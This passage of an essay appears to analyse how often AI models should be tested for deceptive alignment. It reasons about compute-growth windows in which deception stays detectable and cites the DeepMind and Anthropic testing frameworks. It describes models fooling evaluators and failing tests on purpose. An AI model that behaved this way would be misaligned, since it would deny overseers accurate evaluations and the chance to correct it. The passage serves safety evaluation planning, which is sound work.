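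Suppose models become good enough to fool the existing tests at a score of 65. Deception is then visible only between 60 and 65, which is half a tenfold step, or about a threefold increase. A twofold rule guarantees at least one test in that range, but a fourfold rule can miss it. A six-month rule catches it at tenfold growth a year, when models take six months to cross the range, but can miss it at 100-fold growth, when they take three. If the overseers catch a model in that range, they have at least a year and a half before danger at tenfold growth. If they miss it, later models pass every test, and testing more often only adds false reassurance.

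A better test, perhaps one that examines a model's internal workings, might eventually expose a model that scores 75. That would leave the overseers half a tenfold step in compute, which takes six months if compute grows tenfold a year and three months if it grows 100-fold. They would also have only well-hidden examples to study, because nobody had recognised the clumsy ones.

One response is to act once a model is able to deceive, without waiting for evidence that it does. Google DeepMind took this approach in version 2.0 of its framework, which defines capability levels for deceptive alignment and provides for automated monitoring of models that reach the first level. This gives an earlier warning, because a model must have the ability to deceive before it can use it. But like any test of concealment, a test for this ability is most reliable for models too weak to fail on purpose.

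That suggests testing most often well below the dangerous level, while models' deception is still clumsy enough to notice. Anthropic thought in 2023 that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute. For deceptive alignment, testing that often would be most valuable earlier, before anyone considers the models dangerous.
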